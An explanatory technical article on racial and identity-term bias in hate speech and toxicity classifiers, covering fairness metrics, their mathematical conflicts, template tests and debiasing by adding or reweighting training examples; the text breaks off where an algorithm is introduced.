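# Debiasing Hate Speech Classifiers: Methods and Their Cost in Accuracy

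## How hate speech classifiers come to treat groups differently

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely it is that a text attacks people for belonging to a social group. Social media platforms, news sites and AI companies use classifiers because they take in far more text than human moderators could read. Classifiers mistakenly flag some harmless texts and miss some hateful ones. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found that both kinds of mistake affect some groups more than others. Classifiers have flagged harmless sentences for containing the word "gay" or for being in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. They have also missed attacks on some groups more often than the same attacks on others.

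### From text to score to action

The classifier takes a text, x, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and treats every text that scores above it as hateful. This verdict is the prediction, ŷ, while the true label is y. The operator also decides how to act on the results. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangements: some sites delete flagged text automatically, some show the score to a human moderator who decides, and some send only the borderline cases to a human.

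The choice matters because the same bias can do different damage depending on how a site uses the scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google's Jigsaw unit, describes a hypothetical classifier that gives too high a score to every comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the topic becomes hard to discuss there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and use the scores only to decide which to read first, comments containing "gay" are published sooner and other comments later.

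A hate speech classifier learns to score text from examples that people have labeled. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Any pattern that helps predict the labels can survive this process, even if it has nothing to do with hate. Alternatively, an operator can use a large language model (LLM) to classify texts by writing the moderation policy into the prompt in plain words.

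Two numbers describe the mistakes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of hateful texts that it misses. The trouble starts when these rates differ between subgroups, written z, where a subgroup is the set of texts that mention one social group or use its dialect. (Turning that into a definition of fairness is a separate problem, with several competing answers.)

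Five datasets recur in the research. The oldest consists of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters marked each comment as toxic or not. Toxicity is broader than hate speech and includes rudeness, though much of the literature uses the two terms almost interchangeably. Civil Comments, often called Jigsaw, is far larger, with about 2 million comments according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. The company used them for a public competition. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced crowd-sourced annotations of the identities that comments mention.

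The other three datasets are smaller. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, contains 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. In HateXplain, at least three annotators labeled each post and recorded the group under attack and the words that justified their label.

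### Who runs them in 2026

Perspective API, the best-known public classifier, takes in a short text and returns a toxicity score for free. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Its clients included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 research papers that use or study it. AI companies have also used it to remove toxic text from the data on which they train language models, so text that it wrongly flags is left out too. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until 31 December 2026, and the company offers no direct help with switching to another service.

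Platforms are turning to LLMs instead, Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose*. Smaller models fine-tuned for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are also useful because of cost, speed and the need to follow a policy strictly, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

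### Identity terms that occur mostly in abuse

Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the error to how often the word "gay" appeared in toxic comments. It occurred in 3% of them but in only 0.5% of comments overall.

Those two figures are worth a little arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, the share of toxic comments among those that contain a given word is

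P(toxic | word) = P(toxic) × P(word | toxic) / P(word).

P(toxic) is the base rate, the share of all comments labeled toxic. It was 9.6% in the Wikipedia test set. If the training data had about the same base rate, then 0.096 × 3 / 0.5, or roughly 58%, of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that flagged every comment containing the word would have been right more often than not. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 19% for "Muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". These estimates are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

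The model could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description, but the training data had too few harmless uses of the word to correct the model for relying on the word alone. Dixon and colleagues called the result false positive bias and added harmless examples to reduce it. The skew also appears outside Wikipedia data. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain containing neutral identity terms were labeled as hate speech.

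### Annotators who mark harmless AAE as abusive

Bias around identity terms can come from the mix of training texts even when the labels are correct, but with dialect the labels themselves may be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran pairs of harmless sentences through Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, while its African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", got 95%.

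They then looked at the training data. An automatic detector estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, and this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (r = 0.35). Classifiers trained on the two datasets picked the pattern up. These are the shares of harmless tweets, by the datasets' own labels, that each classifier flagged:

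| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. On the Davidson data, the classifier correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, presumably because so many of the AAE tweets had the "offensive" label that flagging nearly all of them was usually correct.

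A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that the labels are wrong, since people might swear more in one dialect. To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets and varied what the workers knew. Without extra information, workers answered "yes" for 42.5% of the AAE tweets when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone. That fell to 33.1% when they were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to think about the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues concede that some of the drop may reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers described themselves as white. Still, the drop is good evidence that a fair part of the "offensive" labels came from workers who lacked context about the dialect or the author.

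Hiring better-informed annotators may not be enough to prevent this bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) included a dataset that feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled. The classifier trained on it flagged tweets in African American language as sexist about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned language.

### Collection by keyword

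Hate speech is rare. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Annotators working from a random sample would spend almost all their time labeling harmless text, so researchers search for tweets that contain suspicious words. The choice of words determines which kinds of abuse the dataset contains and which groups' ordinary speech is collected along with it.

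The Davidson dataset began with a search for about a thousand terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced list of hateful words. Some of these words are common in everyday AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. It also raised the share of tweets labeled "hate speech" or "offensive" to 83%, far above the rate on any real platform. The Founta dataset combined a random sample with keyword matches, which kept the hateful and abusive share lower, at about 32%.

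Searching too narrowly causes the opposite problem. Waseem and Hovy used seventeen search terms to collect tweets for a dataset published in 2016. Most of the tweets they labelled racist were anti-Muslim, and most of those they labelled sexist came from arguments over an Australian television show. Hartmann and colleagues note that a single user wrote 90% of the racist tweets. The dataset contains almost no examples of anti-Black racism, so a classifier trained on it has little chance of recognising it.

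Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and tested all five on two large collections of tweets, one by users whose language a dialect detector matched to Black neighbourhoods and one by users whose language it matched to white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones, a ratio of about 2.7. The classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive, respectively. Every dataset produced a gap of this kind in at least one class.

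These rates measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, because nobody had labelled the tweets in the two collections. Differences in vocabulary could explain part of the gap, so the researchers also compared only tweets containing the same loaded word. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, for example, the Davidson-trained classifier assigned "hate speech" to 57.8% of the black-aligned and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Other gaps persisted. Among tweets with the word "b\*tch", the Founta-trained classifier found hate speech 2.7 times as often in the black-aligned set.

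Both dialect studies, and much later work, rely on the same automatic detector. Its makers trained it on geotagged tweets matched to neighbourhood census figures, and it estimates dialect from vocabulary. It can misjudge individual tweets. In a set of tweets by users who had stated their race, Sap and colleagues found that the detector's AAE estimate correlated with being African American at only r = 0.21, though a perfect correlation was not expected, since many African Americans do not tweet in AAE and some people who do are not African American. A more serious concern, which Davidson and colleagues raise, is that the detector and the classifiers may react to the same words, which would inflate the gap. Sap and colleagues partly address this by sorting tweets by users' stated race instead. Their classifiers still labelled African American users' tweets offensive about 1.5 times as often.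 This gap is smaller than the one found with the detector, but it does not depend on the detector.

### What has changed since

Commercial services still had the identity-term problem when Hartmann and colleagues audited five of them in 2024. In one test, they replaced the name of a majority group in a sentence with that of a minority and compared the scores. Substituting "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. In another test, they gave Google's service 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and it flagged 385. Perspective also made the reverse error on a set of mostly machine-written texts in which the hateful ones insult groups without slurs. It missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

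In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four LLM classifiers on 421 sentence templates, filling each with seven groups in turn so that only the identity term varied. The over-flagging by identity term seen in earlier classifiers had mostly gone, and all four models scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, seemed to flag harmless statements about Black people far more often than those about other groups (10.4%, against at most 3.6% for any other group). But 8 of its 13 errors on these statements involved reclaimed slurs, words that a community has taken back for its own use, and the test suite includes those for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points.

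However, two of the four models missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that named sex as a protected characteristic reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants after it was added. These results come from short artificial sentences and four models from Chinese developers, and the test does not vary dialect, so they are weak evidence of how LLMs treat AAE.

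Chance and Chang address that question more directly. They tested eight LLM-based systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 real posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Every system did worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community at or below the rate expected by chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots rather than posts. Several of the systems, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer models may do better.

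Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-flagging and missed hate both come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. The evidence above mostly fits, although of the five open systems they tested in eleven languages, only one over-flagged most and missed the most hate in the same language. Whether or not they are right about the cause, their warning is sound that a system made less sensitive to spare a dialect's speakers also protects those speakers less. Chance and Chang saw something close to this in ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. When they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones.

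## What it means for a hate speech classifier to be fair

Researchers use a dozen or more measures of fairness, and the same classifier can do well on some and badly on others. Most of the measures compare subgroups of texts, so the result depends on how the researcher grouped the texts and which errors the measure counts.

### The people mentioned, the authors and the targets

Suppose a Christian user posts "I hate all gay people". The post mentions and attacks gay people, but its author belongs to another group. "Some people are gay" mentions the same group without attacking it. The AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" mentions no group and connects to one only through its dialect.

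Dixon and colleagues sort texts by the identity terms in them, since researchers seldom know who the authors and readers are. Borkan sorts texts by the identities that human raters marked in them. Both methods leave out speakers of African American English whose tweets don't mention a group, so measuring bias against these speakers requires sorting by dialect or by author.

False positives silence authors, while false negatives leave targets exposed to abuse. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) focuses on authors. It says that a classifier that removes toxic comments should have the same FPR for every group of users, a requirement it calls "equality of opportunity". Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, focus on targets. They compare recall, the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches (1 − FNR), and also link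 this measure to equality of opportunity.

A study that reports "equal opportunity" may mean equal false positive rates (FPRs) or equal false negative rates (FNRs) across groups. Both readings go back to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which requires that people who merit the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, get it at the same rate in every group. If the person is someone posting a harmless comment, the better outcome is publication, and the criterion requires equal FPRs. If the person is the target of abuse, the better outcome is the comment's removal, and the criterion requires equal FNRs.

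### Error rates, shares flagged and their gaps

Take an invented classifier and test it on 1,000 texts that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Hateful but missed | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless and passed | 400 | 880 |

Half of the texts about group A are hateful, against a tenth of those about group B. The usual measures give these results:

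| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 20% | 2.2% | 17.8 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Share of texts flagged | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Share of flagged texts that are hateful (PPV) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 96% | 16 |

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues also introduced, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups. This means P(ŷ = 1 | y, z) must be the same for every group z, both for harmless texts (y = 0) and for hateful ones (y = 1). The invented classifier violates equalized odds because its error rates differ between groups on harmless texts, although they match on hateful ones. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, so in principle the criterion does not prevent a classifier from being accurate.

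With many groups, researchers often add the gaps up. Dixon and colleagues defined the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σ |FPR_z − FPR|  and  FNED = Σ |FNR_z − FNR|,

where the sums run over the groups and the rates without a subscript cover the whole test set. In the example FPED is 0.178 and FNED is 0. The absolute values remove the direction of the bias, so a group whose harmless texts the classifier flags too rarely adds as much as one whose texts it flags too often. The sums also grow with the number of groups, which makes a total over fifty identity terms incomparable with a total over three. And fifty groups that are each 2 points off give the same FPED as two groups that are each 50 points off, although the second case is much worse for the people in it.

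*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a multimodal moderation system, instead reports the largest gap between any two groups. Unlike a sum, this figure cannot hide one badly treated group, but it is sensitive to chance, because among many pairs some small group will usually have an extreme rate. The audit therefore runs Fisher's exact test on every pair and corrects for the number of pairs. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups really had the same rate. An FPR is calculated from harmless texts only, and there may be very few of them. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), which tests LLM classifiers on HateXplain, the FPRs for eight groups are based on 137 posts in total. Only four of those posts concern Arabs, so changing one verdict moves that group's rate by 25 percentage points.

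Demographic parity ignores the labels and requires that P(ŷ = 1 | z), the share of texts flagged, be the same for every group. The example has a gap of 40 points, but a perfect classifier would have the same gap, since 50% and 10% are the true shares of hateful texts. Real data also has such gaps. Borkan reports that raters labelled 28.4% of the Civil Comments mentioning homosexual people toxic, against 13.7% of those mentioning women. A classifier that reproduced every label would therefore miss parity by almost 15 points, and any classifier that achieved parity would make errors. Hardt and colleagues add that parity does not guarantee fair treatment, since a classifier could satisfy it by flagging the hateful texts about one group and an equal share of randomly chosen texts about another.

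Equal accuracy is also an unreliable criterion, because more false positives for one group can offset more false negatives for the other. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained several versions of BERT, a small language model, on Civil Comments. One version was equally accurate, to two decimal places, on comments mentioning Black people and comments mentioning white people, but its false positive rates for the two groups differed by 3.9 points and its false negative rates by 8.0.

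### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

The invented classifier has equal PPVs and equal FNRs but very different FPRs. That is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate. Out of N texts about the group, Np are hateful, and the classifier flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. Each correctly flagged text comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones on average. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged texts by the number of harmless texts, N(1 − p), gives

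FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Suppose a classifier has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20% for both groups. If 50% of the texts about group A and 10% of the texts about group B are hateful, its false positive rate (FPR) must be 20% for group A and about 2.2% for group B. Lowering group A's FPR to 2.2% would require changing its PPV or its FNR. If the PPV stays at 80%, the classifier must miss 91% of the hateful texts about group A. If the FNR stays at 20%, the PPV for group A must rise to 97%. Moving the threshold would not achieve that, because the classifier would have to separate hateful from harmless texts about group A much better.

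On Civil Comments, a classifier with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups would wrongly flag 7.9% of the harmless comments mentioning homosexual people and 3.2% of those mentioning women.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its critics pointed to unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, and its makers replied that its PPVs were equal. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

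Calibration runs into the same difficulty. If a score is calibrated within a group, meaning that about 70% of the group's texts scored 0.7 are hateful, and likewise for every other score, then the group's average score equals its base rate p. Write m₁ for the average score of its hateful texts and m₀ for that of its harmless ones. Then

p = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

If scores treated both groups equally, m₁ and m₀ would be the same for both, and the equation would have to hold for two different values of p. Both sides are straight lines in p, and two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line, so m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which only a perfect classifier satisfies. Chouldechova credits the result to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

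In hate speech data, though, p is the share of texts that annotators labelled hateful, which may differ from the share that is hateful. Annotators who mark harmless AAE tweets as abusive raise the base rate for AAE and create part of the conflict. Biased labels also undermine equalized odds, because a classifier that reproduced every label, including the biased ones, would show no gap in error rates between groups. Borkan states that the approach assumes reliable labels.

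Even when the labels are sound, the operator has to choose whether to prioritize equal FPRs or equal PPVs. Unequal FPRs matter most on a site that deletes flagged texts automatically, because a group with a higher FPR has a larger share of its harmless texts deleted, even if PPVs are equal. The PPV matters more where moderators read every flagged text, because it determines how much of their time goes to harmless ones.

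### Measures that need no threshold

All of these measures except calibration change when the operator moves the threshold. To evaluate the scores themselves, without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

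Calculating the AUC separately for each group can hide a bias. If a classifier adds the same amount to every score in one group, the ranking inside that group does not change, but its harmless texts may now outscore hateful texts about other groups. Dixon and colleagues dealt with this through the "pinned AUC", calculated on an equal mixture of texts from the group and texts from the whole test set. The measure turned out to shift with the group's base rate, so Borkan replaced it with three AUCs. Write s for the score and "background" for all texts outside the group:

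- Subgroup AUC = P(s of a harmless text in the group < s of a hateful text in the group)
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) = P(s of a harmless text in the group < s of a hateful background text)
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) = P(s of a harmless background text < s of a hateful text in the group)

A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier poorly separates hateful texts about the group from harmless ones. A low BPSN AUC points to false positives for the group at many thresholds, and a low BNSP AUC points to false negatives. For template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It almost always scored hateful sentences with the word above harmless ones with the word, but more often than not it also scored harmless sentences with the word above hateful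 sentences without it. The sixth version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91.

The invented classifier has no scores, but its verdicts can be treated as scores of 0 and 1. Group A then has a subgroup AUC of 0.80, a BPSN AUC of 0.80 and a BNSP AUC of 0.89, while group B has 0.89, 0.89 and 0.80. With only two groups, BNSP for B and BPSN for A compare the same texts, so a low value doesn't show which group's scores are wrong. Group B's low BNSP AUC, for example, doesn't mean that the classifier misses more of the attacks on group B, because group B's FNR is no higher than group A's.

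A shift in scores that is too small to put harmless texts above hateful ones leaves all three AUCs near 1, though it can still cause errors at a badly placed threshold. For such cases Borkan adds the average equality gap, which for hateful texts is

½ − P(s of a hateful background text > s of a hateful text in the group).

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither set tends to score higher. In a simulation with a small upward shift in scores, the AUCs were between 0.99 and 1.0, while the gap was 0.42. Neither kind of measure detects a difference if one group's scores are only more spread out around the same average.

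Three AUCs for each of ten groups make thirty numbers. *HateXplain* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, combines the ten AUCs of each kind into a power mean, ((1/N) Σ m_zᵖ)^(1/p), where m_z is the AUC for group z, N is the number of groups and p is an exponent here, not a base rate. A negative exponent gives the lowest AUCs the most weight. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) still reports these means. They are convenient for ranking models, but they don't show which group a model treats badly.

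Worst-group accuracy goes further and keeps only the lowest figure. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, divides Civil Comments by eight identities and two labels and reports the lowest accuracy among the sixteen sets. Accuracy on a group's harmless texts is 1 − FPR, and on its hateful texts it is 1 − FNR, so

worst-group accuracy = 1 − (the highest FPR or FNR of any group).

The invented classifier's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 80%. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 44.0% for a Civil Comments classifier. The group was harmless comments mentioning Black people, so the classifier wrongly flagged 56% of them. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect how much better the classifier does on other groups, so a classifier that is equally bad for every group can have the same score as one that is bad for only one.

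### Swapping the identity term

Every measure so far, except calibration and the AUCs, can be computed from the counts in the confusion table. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the labels, the predictions and the groups. Such measures cannot show how the classifier would have classified the same sentence if it had been about another group.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured that directly. Their baseline classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. For a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by swapping its identity terms for others, and let f be the score. The counterfactual gap is

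gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

which they then average over the test set. Wang and colleagues use a near twin called individual unfairness:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average over x′ of f(x′)|.

If a text scores 0.5 and its two swapped versions score 0.2 and 0.8, the counterfactual gap is 0.3, but the individual unfairness is 0 because it averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so they cancel.

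Neither formula includes the true label, so a classifier can treat identity terms consistently and still misclassify sentences. Garg and colleagues trained one version of their classifier with every identity term on a list replaced by the same placeholder, so its counterfactual gap for those terms was zero. It scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, above their threshold of 0.5. It therefore flagged both harmless sentences, while the baseline had flagged only one.

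A classifier should not always give equal scores to two comments that differ only in the group they mention. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group. They expect fewer such pairs among harmless comments, so they focus their measurements on those comments.

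A classifier can satisfy counterfactual fairness and fail equalized odds, or the reverse, because groups appear in different contexts. It might correctly classify every sentence people write about each group, yet misclassify sentences nobody writes, created by swapping one group for another. In practice, improving one measure often worsens the other. The placeholder cut the average gap in FPR between identity terms from 0.084 to 0.039 but widened the gap in recall from 0.082 to 0.114. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity terms swapped, average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the FPR gap between comments mentioning Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the FNR gap from 10.0 to 18.5. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that training on swapped texts improved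 counterfactual fairness for harmless texts and worsened it for toxic ones.

### Template test sets

Researchers compare groups on equal terms by writing sentences with a blank and filling the same sentences with each identity term in turn. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 examples from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". Whoever writes a template knows its label in advance.

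Wang and Song used this to separate the effect of the identity term from that of the wording. Their excess error for a group g is

Δ_g = average over templates of (e_g − average of e_h over the other groups h),

where e is 1 if the classifier gets that version of the template wrong and 0 otherwise. They also counted how often the identity term alone changed a verdict. It did so on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, but on only 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

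Scores on templates can differ a good deal from scores on real text, partly because the base rates differ. In Dixon and colleagues' templates, half of the sentences for each term are toxic. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted Wikipedia comments and found that 57.4% of those with "gay" were toxic, compared with 13.1% of those with "black". Zhang and colleagues prove that when base rates are equal, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity and has equal PPVs. The criteria therefore don't conflict in a template set, but they do on the platform, where base rates differ.

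Template sentences are also short and obvious, and they name groups only by the listed words. Borkan's raters could also label comments that referred to a group in other words, such as "same-sex marriage". Two versions of Perspective had lower and more uneven AUCs on those real comments than on the templates, though mostly the same groups had the worst scores. The newer version improved mainly on short real comments, and Jigsaw had added most of its corrective training examples at those lengths.

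A method can improve results on one kind of test and worsen them on the other. When Garg and colleagues added swapped copies to the training data, the counterfactual gap fell from 0.140 to 0.127 on harmless real comments but rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences.

LLMs also make fewer errors on template sentences than on real posts. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged at most 10.4% of the harmless sentences about any group. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, the related model GLM-5.2 labelled 54.7% of the 137 non-hateful HateXplain posts as hate speech, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 40.9%. The models and prompts differ, and HateXplain has a separate label for offensive posts, so some of the 137 may be offensive without being hateful. Even so, low error rates on templates are weak evidence of low error rates on real posts.

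Template labels are also open to dispute. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 test cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." The test suite labels them non-hateful because they attack no protected group. The models evidently learned a broader definition of hate speech, which an operator might share.

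### The constant classifier

A classifier that never flags anything satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity, because its FPR is 0% and its FNR is 100% for every group. Its FPED, FNED and counterfactual gap are also zero. On a site where 11% of texts are toxic, it is 89% accurate. That share is realistic. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) reports that 11.9% of the 247,581 Civil Comments that contain an identity term are toxic.

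A classifier that flags everything also eliminates the gaps, but it would be only 11% accurate on this site. Zhang and colleagues warn that any model that makes the same prediction for every text has an FPED and an FNED of 0 but is useless.

Few debiasing methods produce anything so extreme, but many could move a classifier in that direction. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, again with 11% of texts toxic. Cancelling half of its flags at random would halve every gap in FPR or recall between groups and lower accuracy only from 93.4% to 91.2%, but the classifier would then catch only 40% of toxic texts.

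The F1 score makes this loss visible. It combines precision, which is another name for the PPV, with recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Cancelling half of the flags leaves precision at 66% but lowers F1 from 0.73 to 0.50. A classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 by the usual convention, an AUC of 0.5 and a worst-group accuracy of 0. Its macro F1, a measure many papers report that averages the F1 scores for the toxic and harmless classes, is 0.47. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports AUC and F1 because its data are imbalanced, and also reports the FPR and FNR for comments with and without identity terms.

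AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reflect the drop in precision when toxic texts are rare. Suppose only 1% of texts are toxic, which is closer to a real platform. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% FPR keeps the same AUC, but its precision drops from 66% to 14%, so six out of seven flagged texts are harmless. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, shows this drop.

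## Reweighting and rebalancing the training examples

Early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "gay" because most of the training comments with that word were toxic. The most direct remedy is to add harmless texts that contain the word, or to weight some existing texts more heavily than others during training.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues looked for identity terms whose comments were toxic far more often than average. For each one, they added enough harmless texts containing the term to bring its share of toxic comments down to the dataset's average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be shorter and their classifier was sensitive to length. They added 4,620 texts in total to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments.

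The original problem was that harmless comments with these terms were scarce, so the researchers added text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed was harmless. They checked 1,000 of the additions by hand and found that 99.5% were harmless.

The AUC barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959, and rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on template sentences. FPED fell by 29% and FNED by 16%. A control classifier trained with 4,620 extra texts chosen at random from Wikipedia articles had a slightly higher FPED than the original, so the improvement came from the identity terms rather than the extra text.

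The paper reports an FPED of 74.13 before the change and 52.94 after it. Those can't be totals for a single classifier, since each of the roughly fifty terms can add at most 1. Zhang and colleagues quote a tenth of these figures, probably because the original totals add up ten training runs. If so, a term's FPR differed from the overall FPR by an average of about 15 points before the change and 11 after, which means most of the bias remained.

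Balancing a badly skewed word also takes a lot of new text. The full dataset, including the test comments, has 868 comments containing "gay", of which about 498 are toxic. Lowering the toxic share of these comments to 9.6% would require about 4,300 more harmless comments containing the word.

### Weighting each example by group and label

Zhang and colleagues achieve the same balance without new text. During training, they multiply each text's loss, a measure of how far the model's score is from the label, by a weight.

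To derive the weight, they treat the dataset as a biased sample from an ideal world in which mentioning a group has no connection with toxicity. Write Q for probabilities in the ideal world, P for probabilities in the dataset, and s = 1 if a text made it into the dataset. They make four assumptions:

1. P(x, y, z) = Q(x, y, z | s = 1). The dataset is the part of the ideal world that survived the selection.
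2. Q(y | z) = Q(y). In the ideal world, the group does not predict the label.
3. Q(s = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(s = 1 | y, z) > 0. Selection depends on the label and the group but not otherwise on the wording, and every combination has some chance of selection.
4. P(z) = Q(z). Selection did not change how often each group comes up.

The weight is

w = Q(y) / P(y | z).

The proof takes three steps. By assumption 1 and Bayes' rule,

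P(y | z) = Q(s = 1 | y, z) · Q(y | z) / Q(s = 1 | z).

Assumption 2 turns Q(y | z) into Q(y), and assumption 4 turns Q(s = 1 | z) into Q(s = 1), so

w = Q(s = 1) / Q(s = 1 | y, z).

By assumption 3, the denominator equals Q(s = 1 | x, y, z), and another use of Bayes' rule gives

w = Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z).

Multiplying the loss L by this weight and averaging over the dataset gives Σ P · (Q / P) · L = Σ Q · L, which is the average loss in the ideal world. Training on the weighted dataset therefore amounts to training on a fair sample from that world.

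Assumption 4 matters least. If it fails, the weighted data contain the groups in the wrong proportions, but each text's probability of being toxic is still the ideal one, provided that the text reveals the group.

The algorithm is short:

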